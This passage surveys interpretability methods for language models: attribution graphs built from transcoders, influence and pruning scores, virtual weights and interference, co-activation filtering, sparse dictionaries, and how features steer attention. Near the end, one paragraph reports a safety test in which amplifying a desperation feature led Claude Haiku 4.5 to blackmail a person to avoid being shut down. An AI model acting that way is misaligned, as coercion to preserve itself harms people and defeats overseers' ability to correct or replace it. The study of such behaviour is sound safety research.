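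- Output nodes for the most likely next tokens.

Edges start at embedding, feature or error nodes and end at feature or output nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph explains them.

The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is:

edge(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × Σₗ (*d*ₛ,ₗ)ᵀ *J*ₗ *e*ₜ

- *a*ₛ is the source's activation on this prompt.
- *d*ₛ,ₗ is the decoder vector that the source writes to the MLP output of layer *l*. The sum runs from the layer where the source reads up to the last layer before the target.
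- *e*ₜ is the target's encoder vector.
- *J*ₗ is a matrix that describes how a vector written at layer *l* and the source's position reaches the target's layer and position.

The matrix *J*ₗ is a Jacobian, a table of how much each output number changes per unit change in each input number. Here it adds up every route between the two places. At each layer, a route can stay in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or pass through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's fixed attention strength and a matrix from its weights. The fixed normalising numbers also scale the result. Routes through other features don't count, because those features have their own edges. Apart from the normalisation, the formula reduces to the *a* × (*d* · *e*) of Dunefsky and colleagues when both features are at the same position, no head lies on the route, and the source writes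 to only one layer. For embedding and error nodes, the node's own vector replaces *a*ₛ and the decoder vectors.

In an invented example, the residual stream has two dimensions and *J* is the identity matrix. The source feature has an activation of 2.0 and a decoder vector of (1, 0.5), and the target feature's encoder vector is (0.8, −0.4). The dot product is 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.6, so the edge weight is 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2. The target also receives 0.5 from other features and 0.3 from an error node, and its threshold is 1.5.

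| | With the source | Without the source |
|---|---|---|
| Edge from the source | 1.2 | 0 |
| Edges from other features | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edge from the error node | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total input | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Target's activation (threshold 1.5) | 2.0 | 0 |

The source supplies 60% of the target's input, but removing it removes all of the target's activity. The contributions therefore add up exactly to the target's input, but not to its activation. The last column is also correct only if the other contributions stay the same when the source is removed. In the real model they may change, since the source could also feed some of those other features or affect where heads attend.

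If the source is instead at an earlier token, and a head carries its output to the target with an attention strength of 0.25 and no other change, the edge falls to 0.3, the total input falls to 1.1, and the target is inactive. In this case the target's activity depends on the attention strength, which is held fixed in the graph.

A feature with zero activation has edges of zero, so inactive features don't appear in the graph. This is a problem when a model's answer depends on a feature being off. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku that promote declining to answer. Features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answered, a researcher has to suspect that a suppressed feature matters and add it to the graph by hand.

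A single backward pass through the fixed model, starting from one target's encoder vector, gives the edges from every earlier node to that target, so computing the edges takes less work than the formula suggests. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, contrast this with earlier methods, which either switched off features one at a time, with a separate run of the model for each, or used gradients to get faster but only approximate results. The number of active features still grows with the length of the prompt, so researchers often set a limit. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traced back from only the 7,500 most influential features in each graph.

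### Influence along many paths

A feature can affect the output through other features as well as directly, and a graph may contain far too many paths to list. Ameisen and colleagues add them all up with matrix algebra. They put the edge strengths in a table with one row per target, take absolute values, and divide each row by its total so that it sums to 1. In the example above, the target's incoming edges of 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. If *A* is the resulting matrix, then:

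*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

Each entry of *A* is the weight of a single edge, each entry of *A*² is the total strength of all two-edge paths between two nodes, and so on for higher powers. A path's strength is the product of its edge weights. The sum of these powers has finitely many nonzero terms because edges only lead forward through the model, so no path is infinitely long. Calculating the inverse, where *I* is the identity matrix, gives the whole sum at once.

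Suppose an output node gets 0.5 of its normalised input from the target in the example, 0.3 directly from the source, and 0.2 from other nodes. The source's total influence on the output is then 0.6, with 0.3 from the direct edge and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from the path through the target. When a graph has several output nodes, the researchers average a node's influence across them, weighting each by its token's probability.

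Influence is computed from absolute values, so it does not show whether a feature makes a token more or less likely. Two paths that cancel each other get the same score as two that reinforce each other. The score still seems to be a useful guide to importance. When Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts, influence predicted the change in the model's output better than either the direct edge to the output or the feature's activation.

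### How much of the computation the features account for

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on features and tokens, and how much on unexplained errors. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them roughly as follows:

- **Completeness** is the share of each node's input that comes from features or embeddings and not from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output.
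- **Replacement** is the share of the total influence on the output that travels all the way from the prompt's tokens through features, without starting at an error node.

The target in the example gets 0.15 of its input from an error node, so it would count as 0.85 in the completeness average. The replacement score is stricter because it counts errors anywhere along a path. If 20% of every node's input comes from errors, the completeness score is 0.8 however deep the graph is. But if we trace influence back from the output, only 64% of it is free of errors after two steps, and 41% after four.

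This probably explains much of the difference between CLTs and PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues give scores for a representative prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Both kinds of transcoder had 10 million features in total:

| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 |

PLTs and CLTs leave about the same share unexplained at each node, but paths through the PLT graph tend to be longer, so fewer of them avoid errors altogether. CLTs also had better average scores on a set of ordinary text passages, and switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the graphs more than any other choice of method. Adding more features helped too, with diminishing returns. In their review of replications, Lindsey and colleagues report that CLTs also did better than PLTs on GPT-2, even when both had the same number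 of weights, though the difference was not dramatic.

A replacement model that behaves more like the original does not always have a higher replacement score. In one experiment from the review, further training a set of GPT-2 transcoders to match the model's output probabilities reduced the mismatch from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The training made the outputs more accurate but did not make the features account for more of the graph.

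A graph built from all of a model's own neurons has no error nodes and a perfect replacement score of 1.0, because the neurons reproduce the MLP layers exactly. But far too many neurons are active for anyone to read such a graph, so a fair comparison with transcoders uses the same number of active units. Ameisen and colleagues kept only strongly active neurons and found that both CLTs and PLTs did substantially better. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a more mixed result. With 10 to 100 active units, Google's published Gemma transcoders scored higher than neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active did not. Neuron graphs therefore look like a reasonable choice for models without good transcoders.

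A graph can also fail at the point of interest even when the average score is good. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where the model refused a scrambled-letter request for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. The CLT's training data probably contained little text like this. In the review, Lindsey and colleagues say that error nodes often prevent researchers from tracing important circuits.

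### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning keeps the part with the most influence on the output. The standard procedure has two stages:

1. Rank the nodes by their influence on the output, and keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for 80% of the total influence.
2. Recalculate influence in the smaller graph, and score each edge by its normalised strength times the influence of the node it leads to. Keep the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score.

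Pruning at these thresholds typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep important paths in a graph that a person can still read. Other researchers have used slightly different thresholds. For example, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) kept edges up to 95%.

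When researchers measure the completeness of a pruned graph, they count the discarded nodes as errors, so the score shows how much explanation they have given up. Ameisen and colleagues report these figures for "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
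| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A person can inspect 55 nodes one by one, but nearly a third of the weighted input to those nodes then comes from sources the graph doesn't identify.

Researchers can also get smaller graphs by training transcoders with fewer active features. The replications suggest combining this with pruning. For GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a transcoder should have about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph needs, with pruning to remove the rest.

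### Tracing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model could hardly have memorised its acronym. The model also has to combine all three letters in one forward pass, because its vocabulary has a single token for "dag" (a special token earlier in the prompt marks the capitals).

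The graph contains three main paths, one for each missing letter:

- Features for "Digital" feed features that promote a D as the first of the remaining letters.
- Features for "Analytics" feed a feature that promotes an A in the second place.
- Features for "Group" feed features that promote a G in the third place.

The letter features feed features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Between them are "say DA" features, which are the clearest intermediate result in the graph because they combine information from "Digital" and "Analytics" and pass it on to the "DAG" features.

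The word features are at the positions of their words, and the letter features are at the end of the prompt. Attention heads carry information from the word features to the letter features, and the edges between them include this step. Each word also has a direct edge to the output, which represents information that heads carry to the end of the prompt without another feature processing it. Two more groups of features promote the answer, one active inside acronyms generally and the other on an N at the start of an acronym.

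The word "National" has very little influence in the graph, although its first letter is the one already in the prompt. The researchers suggest that the word mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which would help the model start from the second word. They can't confirm this from the graph because it holds attention fixed.

Each of these steps is a group of similar features that the researchers put together by hand. For example, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but all that matters here is that the word starts with D. The researchers tested the groups by reversing the activations of one group at a time in the original model, with attention held fixed. Reversing the features for a word reduced the activity of the features for its initial, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" reduced the activity of the "say DA" features. However, if an edge connects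 two groups directly, the method of calculation almost guarantees that reversing the first will reduce the activity of the second, so effects that have to pass through an intermediate group are a better test.

The evidence that the intermediate groups themselves affect the output is weaker. Reversing either the feature for the letter A or the "say DA" features changed the output only slightly. The researchers point out that the A group contains a single feature, compared with six for D, and that it acts on the output through other features. When they pushed it to −5 times its original activation, the output did change. The effects may also be small because the direct edges from the words give the model a second route to the answer.

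The published diagram is also much simpler than the pruned graph, which already omits parts of the full graph. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately leave necessary but uninteresting parts out of such diagrams, so they chose not to calculate completeness for them. The acronym diagram therefore shows an important part of what the model does on this prompt, but nobody has measured how large a part.

### Open tools

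Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced circuit-tracer, a free library for making attribution graphs. It initially supported two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. People can use the library without writing code on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, where users had made more than 7,000 graphs by August 2025.

Given a prompt, circuit-tracer builds an attribution graph by tracing back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability. It then prunes the graph and displays it so the user can label and group the nodes. The user can also set any feature to a new value and see how the output changes. The library does not train transcoders, so it works only on models that already have them. In Hanna and colleagues' 2025 paper, the largest such model had 14 billion parameters.

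In spring 2026, PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page listed these models, with sizes in parameters:

| Model | Sizes | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | PLT and CLT |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | PLT and CLT |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | PLT |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | CLT |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | PLT |

According to Neuronpedia, circuit-tracer has also supported any model in the widely used Transformers library since January 2026, provided the user has transcoders for the model and writes a short description of its parts. Some transcoders come from model developers, such as the per-layer and cross-layer ones for Gemma 3 in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026), Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that also contain attention features, from the research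 group OpenMOSS.

Other tools train the transcoders. The research organisation EleutherAI has one library for training CLTs and another for making graphs. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) combine both jobs with automatic descriptions of the features, and use circuit-tracer for the graphs. They trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with about a million features in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. Storage was a serious obstacle, because the recorded activity for 300 million tokens of training text would have filled about 20 terabytes. They reduced this to about 4 terabytes by storing the numbers less precisely and compressing them.

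On GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95. Both are higher than the scores for the 18-layer model, but the models and prompts differ, so the newer CLTs aren't necessarily better. The researchers also tried training a CLT to maximise the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy. They went back to minimising reconstruction error, which only indirectly makes the graph more complete.

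## Connections between features that hold across prompts

An attribution graph shows how features interact on one prompt, given that prompt's activations and attention patterns. If the graph shows a Dallas feature feeding a Texas feature, we still don't know whether the Dallas feature does so whenever it is active, or whether features for Houston and Austin do the same. Researchers need general rules of this kind to predict what a model will do on prompts they haven't tried.

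Researchers could make attribution graphs for many prompts and look for edges that recur, but similar prompts often activate different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. The alternative is to start from the weights, which are the same for every prompt.

### Virtual weights

Of the routes from one feature to a later one, only the direct route through the residual stream at the same token position has a strength that doesn't depend on attention or on other features. Ameisen and colleagues call this strength the virtual weight. For a source feature *s* and a target feature *t* in a CLT, it is:

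*V*ₛₜ = (Σₗ *d*ₛ,ₗ) · *e*ₜ

As in the edge formula, the sum runs over the source's decoder vectors for the layers before the target, and *e*ₜ is the target's encoder vector. In the invented example from the previous section, the virtual weight is 0.6, and the source's activation of 2.0 made the edge 1.2. On a prompt where its activation is 0.5, the same connection contributes 0.3. (The model's normalisation also rescales the contribution on each prompt.)

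A full table of virtual weights would show how the CLT's features connect to one another, and parts of it are readable. In Haiku, features for harmful requests in general receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm, and the virtual weights among addition features also form a clear pattern. But most of the table is hard to understand. Ameisen and colleagues found that the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games connected it to another game-name feature and one for Ultimate frisbee, but also to many features with no clear relation to games.

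### Interference

Many of these puzzling connections are probably interference, caused by the accidental overlaps between feature directions mentioned earlier. Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features from their 18-layer model and checked whether the features joined by each connection were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights (the top one in a million), a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. Those weights had no effect on that text, though they might matter on other text.

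*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal research note, explains where such weights come from. The pentagon described earlier, with five features stored in two dimensions, is an example. Suppose the network only has to store the features and read them out again, so each feature should feed only itself. If the five directions have length 1, each feature's weight to itself is 1, but its weight to each of its two neighbours is 0.31 (the cosine of 72°), and its weight to each of the other two is −0.81. These extra connections don't help with the task, but they are unavoidable with only two dimensions. A small negative bias cancels the 0.31, and the cut-off at zero removes the −0.81.

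Olah and colleagues trained larger networks of this kind, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. In two networks trained from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The useful weights also tended to be larger in this simple case. In a more realistic version, where 128 features in 16 dimensions had to feed one another in groups, useful and interference weights overlapped in size. A size threshold would therefore discard some real connections and keep some interference.

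The note gives two definitions of interference. In the first, interference is the difference between the observed weight and the weight the model would have if it had enough room for every feature. In the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the model's prediction loss. Both take too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model, because a CLT with tens of millions of features has hundreds of trillions of feature pairs.

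Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the second definition to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. This model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last token before the answer is "IN", and the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to the output promotes "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output there. By contrast, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text all promoted sensible continuations. The size of a virtual weight is thus a poor guide to its usefulness, though it isn't always misleading.

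Ignoring interference weights has risks, because they are still part of the model. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. Such an input might activate two features that are never active together in ordinary text. The researchers think alignment work can probably ignore interference, but say this claim needs serious scrutiny.

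### Weighting connections by co-activation

A cheaper way to filter out interference is to combine each virtual weight with data on how often the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues describe two such scores. For a source feature *i* and a target feature *j*, expected residual attribution (ERA) is:

ERA = E[*a*ᵢ · 1(*a*ⱼ > 0)] × *V*ᵢⱼ

Here E means the average over many tokens, and 1(*a*ⱼ > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is the average contribution that the source makes through the residual stream, counting only tokens on which the target is active. The second score, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active, since weak activations often have mixed meanings:

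TWERA = (E[*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ] / E[*a*ⱼ]) × *V*ᵢⱼ

Dividing by the target's average activation means that a target doesn't get a low score just for being rare. Suppose that in 1,000 tokens, the target is active on ten, always at 2, and the source is active at 3 on the same ten. Then E[*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ] is 0.06 and E[*a*ⱼ] is 0.02, so the co-activation factor is 3. The table compares this pair with two others, all with invented numbers:

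| Connection | Virtual weight | Co-activation factor | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference between features that are never active together | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful connection between features that are active together | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Source that always switches the target off | −4 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA moves the useful connection in the second row from last place to first. For the game-name feature, it also removes many of the unrelated connections from the top of the list and keeps the other game-name feature and the frisbee feature there.

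The third row shows that TWERA handles inhibition poorly. If one feature reliably prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so TWERA scores their connection as it would interference. Ameisen and colleagues point out that any filter based on co-activation will miss such connections.

TWERA also relies heavily on the co-activation data. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores, so the score does more than remove large interference weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that the results therefore depend on the dataset and can differ greatly from the transcoder's own weights. Relying on co-activation also brings back the problem of common causes. If a third feature makes two others active together, a slight accidental overlap in their directions is enough to give the pair a noticeable score.

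TWERA leaves out attention because the virtual weight covers only the route through the residual stream at one token position. In the Dallas question, TWERA would miss any connection that carries information from the word "Dallas" to the position where the answer appears. Including such connections would require a separate weight for each attention head, more weights for chains of heads, and a description of when each head attends to which positions.

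Someone who looked only at positive weights through the residual stream would miss both the input that activates one feature in Turner and colleagues' small model and the input that makes it selective. The feature is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, but a contribution through attention almost cancels them. Attention to code-related tokens earlier in the text activates the feature, but this input is about as strong on other whitespace as on line breaks. Negative weights from the other whitespace tokens keep the feature from responding strongly there.

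### Using connections to tell similar features apart

Researchers usually label a feature using the passages that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes. In a May 2026 post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner showed that features can look alike by both measures and still have different effects. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to be about green. Suppressing feature B changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing feature A had no effect.

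Ranking the features that A and B feed by TWERA helped to explain the difference. Feature A mostly feeds features for hex codes, the digits and letters that specify colours in computer code. Feature B feeds features for naming colours in several languages, including one that promotes the word "green". This suggested that feature A would matter for a question about hex codes. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, suppressing feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

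They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one, and varied the information it received. The score is the rank of the correct feature, rescaled so that 0 is first place and 1 is last. Random guessing would average 0.5.

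| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those passages and the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those passages and the features it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, the improvement from 0.457 to 0.355 would move the correct feature from an average rank of about 2.8 to about 2.4. The gain is modest and was measured on ten groups, and the researchers present the work as preliminary. Still, it suggests that TWERA captures some information about causal effects that the usual descriptions leave out.

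The researchers also applied the method to a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and can blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, one fed features that suggested acting on it, while the others fed features about discussing it. Amplifying that one feature led the model to blackmail, but amplifying the others did not.

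### Dictionaries trained to have few connections

Instead of filtering connections after training, researchers can train dictionaries whose features have fewer of them. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, compare this to programming. A function with five inputs is much easier to understand than one with 32,000. They train two SAEs together, one on the input of an MLP layer and one on its output, with this loss:

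loss = reconstruction errors of both SAEs + (λ/*k*²) Σ |*J*ᵢⱼ|

*J*ᵢⱼ is the change in output feature *i* per unit change in input feature *j*, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and *k* is the number of features active per token in each SAE. With *k* = 32, at most 1,024 entries of *J* can be nonzero for a given token, so the calculation is feasible. Training the pair of SAEs took about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

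At moderate values of λ, the method made most connections much weaker with little loss of reconstruction quality. *J* strictly describes only very small changes, but it also worked for larger ones. When the researchers subtracted 1 from an input feature's activation (typically 2.5), *J* predicted the size of the change in the output feature almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. However, the method covers only one MLP layer at a time. It also penalises connections separately for each token, so an output feature can depend on a few inputs in each context but on many across all prompts, because the inputs can differ between contexts.

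*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon et al., 2025) proposes another design, the Staircase SAE, in which each layer's SAE reuses all the features of the earlier layers' SAEs and adds some new ones. A concept that persists in the residual stream can then keep the same feature across layers instead of appearing as several connected ones. Of the features active at a layer, 55–75% came from earlier layers.

Fillingham and colleagues also built a benchmark, SCALAR, to measure how few connections a pair of SAEs needs. They rank the connections between the two SAEs by estimated importance, keep only the top *n*, and measure how far the model's output moves from the original. Repeating this for many values of *n* gives a curve, and the area under it is the absolute score. The relative score divides that area by the number of possible connections. Lower is better for both. On a four-layer model with 216,000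 parameters, trained on Shakespeare, the new designs compared with ordinary SAEs as follows:

| Design | Part of the model between the two SAEs | Absolute score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | MLP layer | 8.54% better | 8.54% better |
| Staircase | MLP layer and the residual stream around it | 19.24% better | 59.67% better |
| Staircase | Whole transformer layer | 29.46% worse | 63.15% better |

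The large relative gains for Staircase SAEs come mostly from dividing by the number of possible connections. Across the last transformer layer, their absolute score was 125.53% worse than that of ordinary SAEs, but they had 20 times as many possible connections, so their relative score was 88.83% better. Fillingham and colleagues consider the relative score fairer for comparing designs, but they acknowledge that adding inactive features would improve it too. The absolute score seems more relevant to someone trying to read a circuit, because it reflects how many connections they would have to keep. Staircase SAEs had a better absolute score only at the first layer.

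The Jacobian SAEs beat ordinary SAEs overall and in the two middle layers, but did worse in the first and last. On GPT-2 small, the researchers report the gain from Staircase SAEs only in relative terms, as 38.7%. Individual Staircase features seem no harder to read than ordinary ones. In a blind comparison on the same model, human judges preferred the ordinary feature 348 times and the Staircase feature 342 times, and had no preference 310 times.

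Sparsely connected CLTs come closest to a fixed set of connections for all prompts. During training, a mask sets most virtual weights to exactly zero, so each feature can receive input from only a few earlier features, whatever the prompt. Because the mask isn't based on co-activation, it can in principle keep inhibitory connections that TWERA would miss.

The main difficulty is the memory needed to learn whether to keep or remove each possible connection. A CLT with 10 million features spread evenly over 17 layers has about 47 trillion pairs of features at different layers. Storing one two-byte number for each pair would take more than 90 terabytes. Considering only 1,000 candidate sources per feature would reduce that to about 20 gigabytes, but this requires a way to choose the candidates. Choosing them by co-activation would likely miss inhibitory connections again.

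### Whether sparser connections are more faithful

A dictionary with few connections is easier to read, but the sparsity could reflect how the model computes or be imposed by the dictionary's training. Farnik and colleagues tested this by training Jacobian SAEs on both a trained transformer and one with random weights. Connections were much sparser in the trained transformer, and the sparsity penalty on connections also made more difference there. This is good evidence that some of the sparsity reflects structure the model learned, but it doesn't show that any particular connection is real.

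Pushing further for sparsity can make a dictionary less accurate. Fillingham and colleagues calculated a second version of their score, which compares the reduced circuit with the output of the model when it runs on the SAEs' reconstructions. This version mostly measures how few connections the SAEs need to reproduce their own behaviour. In one middle layer, the strongest Jacobian penalty improved this score by a factor of about 11 compared with ordinary SAEs. But the standard SCALAR score, which compares the circuit with the original model, became about 2.6 times worse. The circuit had become much simpler, but it was a simpler account of a model that behaved less like the original. (Training a transcoder to match the original layer's Jacobian, instead of making the Jacobian sparse, aims more directly at faithfulness.)

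Training the language model itself to be sparse avoids the need for a stand-in. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train transformers with most of their weights at zero, then prune them to isolate the part responsible for a simple task. The resulting circuits often contain neurons that match natural concepts. But sparser weights make the model less capable, and the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't match the model's true computations. Pruning finds a small circuit that can do the task, but the full model may do it another way.

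Turner and colleagues measured how sparse the connections are in a model whose training did not encourage sparsity. Their one-layer model has about 331 million connections when written out as virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They ranked these by effectiveness, which measures how much each one changes the output probabilities. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But removing 99%, which leaves about as many weights as the original model has, seriously damaged the model's performance.

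In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% lowered the loss on average, most of them very slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that the best 2.43% of connections would preserve 90% of the total benefit, if removing many at once had no additional effects. That is about 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of weights in the original model. A diagram with a few strong connections would therefore leave out many weak ones that the model uses. The researchers suspect that the choice of units is the problem, and that a better set of features would need fewer connections.

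Virtual weights are also hard to test in the original model. Each one is a product of several weight matrices that many other connections share, so researchers can't delete it without changing those connections too. They can instead change the source feature on many prompts and check whether the target feature responds as the weight predicts.

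## How features determine where attention looks

Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they can't show why a head took information from one token rather than another, and sometimes that choice is most of the computation. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and its next sentence breaks off at "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the standard graph, features for "Sally" at the first mention feed the output "Sally" directly. This is correct, but it doesn't show how the model picked "Sally" out of all the earlier words. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question, the graph shows the letter B feeding the answer B but not how the model chose that option.

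In *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the core remaining problem in understanding attention was to explain why attention heads attend where they do. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain this in terms of features and add the explanation to the attribution graph.

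### Queries, keys and values

An attention head multiplies residual stream vectors by three fixed matrices. At the position that is gathering information, this gives a query, which represents roughly what the head is looking for. At each position the head could read from, it gives a key, which the head compares with the query, and a value, which is the content the head copies if it attends there. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, write the calculation roughly as follows, where *q* is the query, *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the key and value at position *i*, and *n* is the number of dimensions in the query:

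scoreᵢ = *q* · *k*ᵢ / √*n*

attentionᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

output = *W*ₒ Σᵢ attentionᵢ *v*ᵢ

The second line, called the softmax, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. With only two positions, scores of 4.9 and 2.9 give them 88% and 12% of the attention. The queries and keys determine these shares, and the head copies information from each position's value in proportion to its share.

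### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The score is a product of two vectors, and each vector is a sum of contributions from features. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features, as (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) gives four terms. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the formula:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *z*ᵢ *z*ⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ + bias terms

Here *z*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i* at the query position, *z*ⱼ is the activation of feature *j* at the key position, and *s*ᵢⱼ is a fixed number computed from the two features' decoder vectors and the head's weights. Kamath and colleagues also include terms for the part of each vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the total equals the true score.

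Suppose the aunt is called Mary Sue, and the model has to continue after the second "Aunt Mary". Haiku answers "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two separate interactions behind this. One matches "Mary" with a feature for the token after "Mary", and the other matches features for names of aunts and uncles at both positions. With invented numbers, the score for attending from the second "Mary" to "Sue" could be:

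| Query feature (activation) | Key feature (activation) | Fixed number for the pair | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | Token after "Mary" (3) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| "Mary" (2) | Name of an aunt or uncle (2) | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle (1) | Token after "Mary" (3) | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle (1) | Name of an aunt or uncle (2) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | | | **4.9** |

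If the only other candidate has a score of 2.9, "Sue" gets 88% of the attention. Removing the "token after Mary" feature lowers the score for "Sue" to 2.2 and its share of the attention to 33%. A pair of features contributes nothing to the score unless both are active, so we can't divide the pair's contribution between them.

With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs to consider for a single pair of tokens. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest. Wynrow and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, had earlier tried to learn which pairs matter, because they thought most pairs only add noise that hardly affects the attention after the softmax.

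### Finding the heads that carry an edge

A list of feature pairs is useful only if we know which head to look at. In a transcoder graph, an edge can span many layers, and its strength is the sum of the contributions from every route through the heads in those layers. If each layer has ten heads and a route can use one of them or skip the layer, five layers allow 11⁵ routes, or about 161,000.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge is then the sum of a part carried by attention, a part that passes through the MLP layer and a part that simply stays in the stream. The attention part splits further into one "head loading" for each head *h*:

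loading = *a*ₛ *a*ₜ (*v*ₜ · *O*ₕ*V*ₕ*v*ₛ) × attentionₕ

In this formula, *a*ₛ and *a*ₜ are the activations of the source and target features, *v*ₛ and *v*ₜ are their decoder vectors, and *V*ₕ and *O*ₕ are the head's value and output matrices. The last factor is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's, so a head that would copy the feature well but attends elsewhere gets a loading near zero. To explain an edge, a researcher finds the heads with the highest loadings, then looks at the largest feature pairs for those heads at those two positions.

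The drawback is that, unlike with transcoders, edges through MLP layers are not linear, so they may be hard to interpret or hold only for the prompt being studied. The researchers accepted this because the alternatives they tried built up so much reconstruction error that error nodes dominated the graphs. OpenMOSS instead trained a replacement for the attention layers. In the graphs that Lin and colleagues announced for Qwen3-1.7B, each attention node comes with a list of the feature pairs that contributed most to where it attends.

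### How the model finds "Sally"

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" to the features that promote saying "Sally" at the end. The largest feature pairs in these heads suggest two overlapping searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle.

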